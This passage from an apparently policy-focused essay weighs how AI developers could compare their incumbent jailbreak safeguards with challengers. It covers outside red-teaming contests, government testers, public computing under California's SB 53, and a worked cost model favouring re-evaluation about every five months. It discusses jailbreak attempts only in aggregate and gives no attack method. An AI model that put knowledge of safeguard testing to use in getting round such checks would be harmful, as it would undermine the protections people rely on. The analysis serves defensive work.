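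Gray Swan's recurring contests already provide part of what a standing test needs, but participants mostly choose their own targets. Ideally, an outside body would run the test, because a developer that owns the incumbent method has an interest in the result. Government testers could do this, and Anthropic has promised them early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

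Reserving money or computing time for challengers would help those that haven't had the incumbent's years of tuning. In the example where the challenger improves from 85% to 95%, the developer could tune it in a shadow deployment and avoid the early losses. California might eventually provide some computing power for outside researchers. SB 53 set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster for safe AI, and the consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, according to ZwillGen. The law doesn't reserve any of the cluster's capacity for rival safeguards.

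With the opening numbers, a two-month test prevents 290 more successful attempts in a year than switching immediately. The test is worth running unless the same staff and computing time could prevent more than 290 elsewhere.

Scheduling re-evaluations stops a developer from keeping the incumbent just because nobody has asked for a comparison. Suppose that once a year, at an unpredictable time, a challenger appears that would prevent 50 more successful attempts a month than the incumbent. Each evaluation uses resources that could have prevented 50 successful attempts in some other way. On average, a challenger is evaluated half an interval after it appears, where the interval is the time between evaluations.

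| Months between evaluations | Yearly cost of delay | Yearly cost of evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 600 | 625 |
| 5 | 125 | 120 | 245 |
| 12 | 300 | 50 | 350 |

The best interval here is about five months, and it would be shorter if evaluations were cheaper or good challengers appeared more often. California's yearly review covers the developer's framework, so a company could complete it without comparing the incumbent method with any alternative. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, also requires developers to describe any criteria that trigger an update to the framework. A developer could set similar triggers for its safeguards, comparing them with alternatives every five months, or sooner if it releases a more capable model or someone reports a serious jailbreak.
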